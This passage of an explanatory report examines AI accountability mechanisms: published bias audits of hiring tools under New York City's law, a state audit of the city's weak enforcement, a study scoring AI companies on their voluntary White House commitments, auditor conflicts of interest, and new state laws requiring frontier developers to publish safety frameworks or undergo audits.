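The audits that employers did publish contained 386 impact ratios, of which only nine were below 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that, in their experience, many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall short of that rule. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues also know of one employer that took down a report showing ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may have stopped using the tool in the city.

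Selective publication could produce this pattern even if every published figure were correct. Suppose auditors test 100 tools, of which 40 do well and 60 fall below 0.8 for some group. If 20 of the employers with good results publish them and only three of the others do, 87% of the 23 published reports will be favourable. Employers have a financial reason to withhold bad results. The maximum fine for one continuing violation is about $547,500 a year, while a bad result on a public website could help someone bring a far more expensive discrimination case.

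Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours collecting every published audit they could find up to November 2024 for *Auditing the Audits*. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. According to an industry report, more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. But a lot of that software may fall outside the law, so the gap is limited evidence of non-compliance.

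Gerchick and colleagues also examined the audits' contents. Many audits lacked data on applicants' sex or race, combined data in ways the reports did not make clear, or made questionable use of test data in place of real applications. Missing data can change whether a tool satisfies the four-fifths rule. Suppose a tool selected 200 of the 400 applicants known to be men and 180 of the 400 known to be women, which gives women an impact ratio of 0.9. Another 200 applicants did not state their sex. If 100 of them were men, of whom the tool selected 60, and 100 were women, of whom it selected 20, the true selection rates are 52% for men and 40% for women, and the ratio drops to 0.77. Gerchick and colleagues found that, once they allowed for missing data, many tools that appeared to satisfy the rule could in fact be violating it. This does not show that the tools did violate it, because the missing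 applicants' sex or race is unknown.

Part of the difficulty is that, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out in its case study of the law, the city's rules let auditors decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. According to Wright and colleagues, auditors also usually lack direct access to the tool's training data and inner workings, because the vendor controls them, not the employer.

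### The state comptroller's audit of the city

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of the department's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

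The department examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, which involved the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies had published the results, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Both reviewers had the same evidence, so the difference must come mainly from how they examined it. The department had a formal workbook for such reviews and could consult the city's technology office, but it didn't use either when it made its decisions.

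The 17 potential problems are not proven violations, and one company may account for several of them. The figure also cannot be used to estimate compliance across the city, because the department chose its 32 companies from Cornell University and American Civil Liberties Union lists of employers with published audits. Those lists left out employers that had published nothing, including any that ignored the law completely.

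The department relied mostly on complaints to find other violations, and it received very few. The state auditors tested the complaint system by calling the city's 311 information line. Three-quarters of their calls about automated hiring tools never reached the department, and an operator told one caller to complain to the employer. Job seekers may also not know that a tool rejected them, so the low number of complaints is poor evidence that employers were complying.

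The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It rejected proposals to study why complaints were so rare and to look for violations without waiting for a complaint. Wright and colleagues had understood the law to give the department no power to look for violations in this way, but the state auditors concluded that the department had that power.

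DLA Piper advises employers on complying with such laws, and Timko and Schmidt write for a consultancy that offers help with the audits. Both firms have a commercial interest in making future enforcement sound strict, but less obvious reason to distort the counts, on which their accounts agree.

### Scoring AI companies on their White House commitments

In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to have people attack their models to find weaknesses, to report publicly on their models' capabilities and limits, and to research risks to society such as bias. These commitments overlap with AI ethics principles but give more weight to safety and security. The government set up no way to monitor compliance.

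*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators and scored each of the 16 companies on all of them. A company received a point if the researchers found sufficient evidence in its own public documents, available by the end of 2024, that it had done what the indicator required. Two researchers scored every item independently and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (75.6%). The whole team settled the rest.

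Companies scored about 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 indicators (83%), and Apple scored lowest, with four (13%), although it had signed only about five months earlier.

A zero means that the researchers did not find enough public evidence. The company may have broken its promise, or it may have kept it without publishing anything. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly. For example, eleven companies scored zero for protecting model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Some may have had weak security, but a company with excellent security might also prefer not to describe it to potential thieves. Still, each of the three indicators for this commitment was met by at least one company, so the others could probably have disclosed something without helping an attacker.

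The paper gives two averages for this commitment, 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results. The higher figure cannot be right, because eleven companies scored zero and none of the other five met all three indicators, so the average could not exceed 21%.

The zeros are easier to interpret where a company would gain nothing from secrecy. A company seems to have nothing to lose by stating that its safety team can block a launch, yet only Google and Inflection received the point for empowering their trust and safety teams. To receive it, a company needed documents that identified such a team and indicated that it had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks.

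A point does not prove good conduct either. Wang and colleagues used only what companies published about themselves and excluded press reports, leaks and outside analysis. This was fair to the companies, since each could control its own score, but it meant that the study checked companies' promises against their own further statements. Fourteen companies received full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, although only eight of the 16 make models that generate them. Meta received the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, even though the researchers note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

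The study is best understood as a test of whether outsiders can confirm that companies kept their promises. On average, they could not confirm this for nearly half of the indicators.

### Checks that depend on the company being checked

An outside check is reliable only to the extent that the checker is free to report a failure. Some people McCormack and colleagues interviewed described how certification works at their companies, using the example of ISO 27001, an international standard for information security. Bonuses often depended on company objectives, which could include obtaining a certificate, so employees had a financial reason to assess their own systems as compliant. Interviewees thought this arrangement made it possible, and profitable, to do the minimum or even lie.

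The outside auditors had incentives of their own, because the companies they audited paid them. In some cases, auditor and company discussed the findings before the auditor wrote the official report, which gave the company a chance to influence it before there was any record. These discussions can help an auditor correct mistakes, such as a misread document, before publication. But if the auditor drops a genuine finding at this stage, readers of the report will not know it existed.

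This evidence is thin. Only two of the 15 interviewees, both in IT infrastructure or security, raised financial pressure on auditors, and the paper does not report that either had seen an auditor approve a system that should have failed. The standard concerned information security, not AI ethics. The evidence that certification can mislead is itself self-reported. Air-quality studies cited by Wright and colleagues provide some support from another field, having found false or fabricated data from regulated firms and third-party auditors.

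A lenient auditor can make a certificate almost worthless without forgery. Suppose 70 of 100 AI systems meet a standard. A strict auditor certifies those 70 and mistakenly passes six of the other 30, so 92% of the certified systems meet the standard. A lenient auditor, anxious to keep clients, certifies the same 70 and passes 24 of the others, so only 74% of the certified systems meet the standard. That is barely more than the 70% a customer could expect without a certificate.

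AI ethics may suffer from this more than information security does, because the auditor has more room for judgement. Two interviewees wanted certificates that someone could validate with numbers, and several complained that existing audits check whether documents exist more than whether they are good. The bank could reduce the problem by having its board's audit committee, rather than the lending director, choose and pay the auditor, and by no longer tying bonuses to certification. It could also keep the auditor's first draft on file. But the bank would still be the client, so having a regulator assign auditors would remove more of the pressure.

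### Legal duties to publish and be audited

California now requires the largest AI developers to publish documents that outsiders can compare with the companies' conduct, and New York will do the same from 1 January 2027, when its RAISE Act takes effect. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they manage the most serious risks from their models, and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects some whistleblowers. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the New York law will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

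Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers (law firm Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). The audits begin in 2028, so there are no results yet.

A missing document should be easier to interpret under these laws than in New York City, where an employer can argue that its hiring software falls outside the law because it merely informs a human decision. A company that trains frontier models and earns billions of dollars a year cannot plausibly claim to be outside the RAISE Act, so its failure to publish a framework would be strong evidence of a breach.

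Even if a framework exists, it would show only what the company says it does. The Illinois audits could go further if auditors can examine internal records and test whether staff follow the framework. New York City's experience suggests questions to ask when the first reports appear: who chose the auditor, what access the auditor had, whether the public can see unfavourable findings, and whether any official reads the reports closely enough to find their flaws.

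All three laws apply to a few companies and deal mainly with safety, especially the risk of catastrophic harm. A frontier developer could comply with all three and still neglect much of what its own AI ethics principles promise on fairness or transparency. None of them would require the bank to publish its fairness guideline or let an independent auditor rerun the comparison between men and women.
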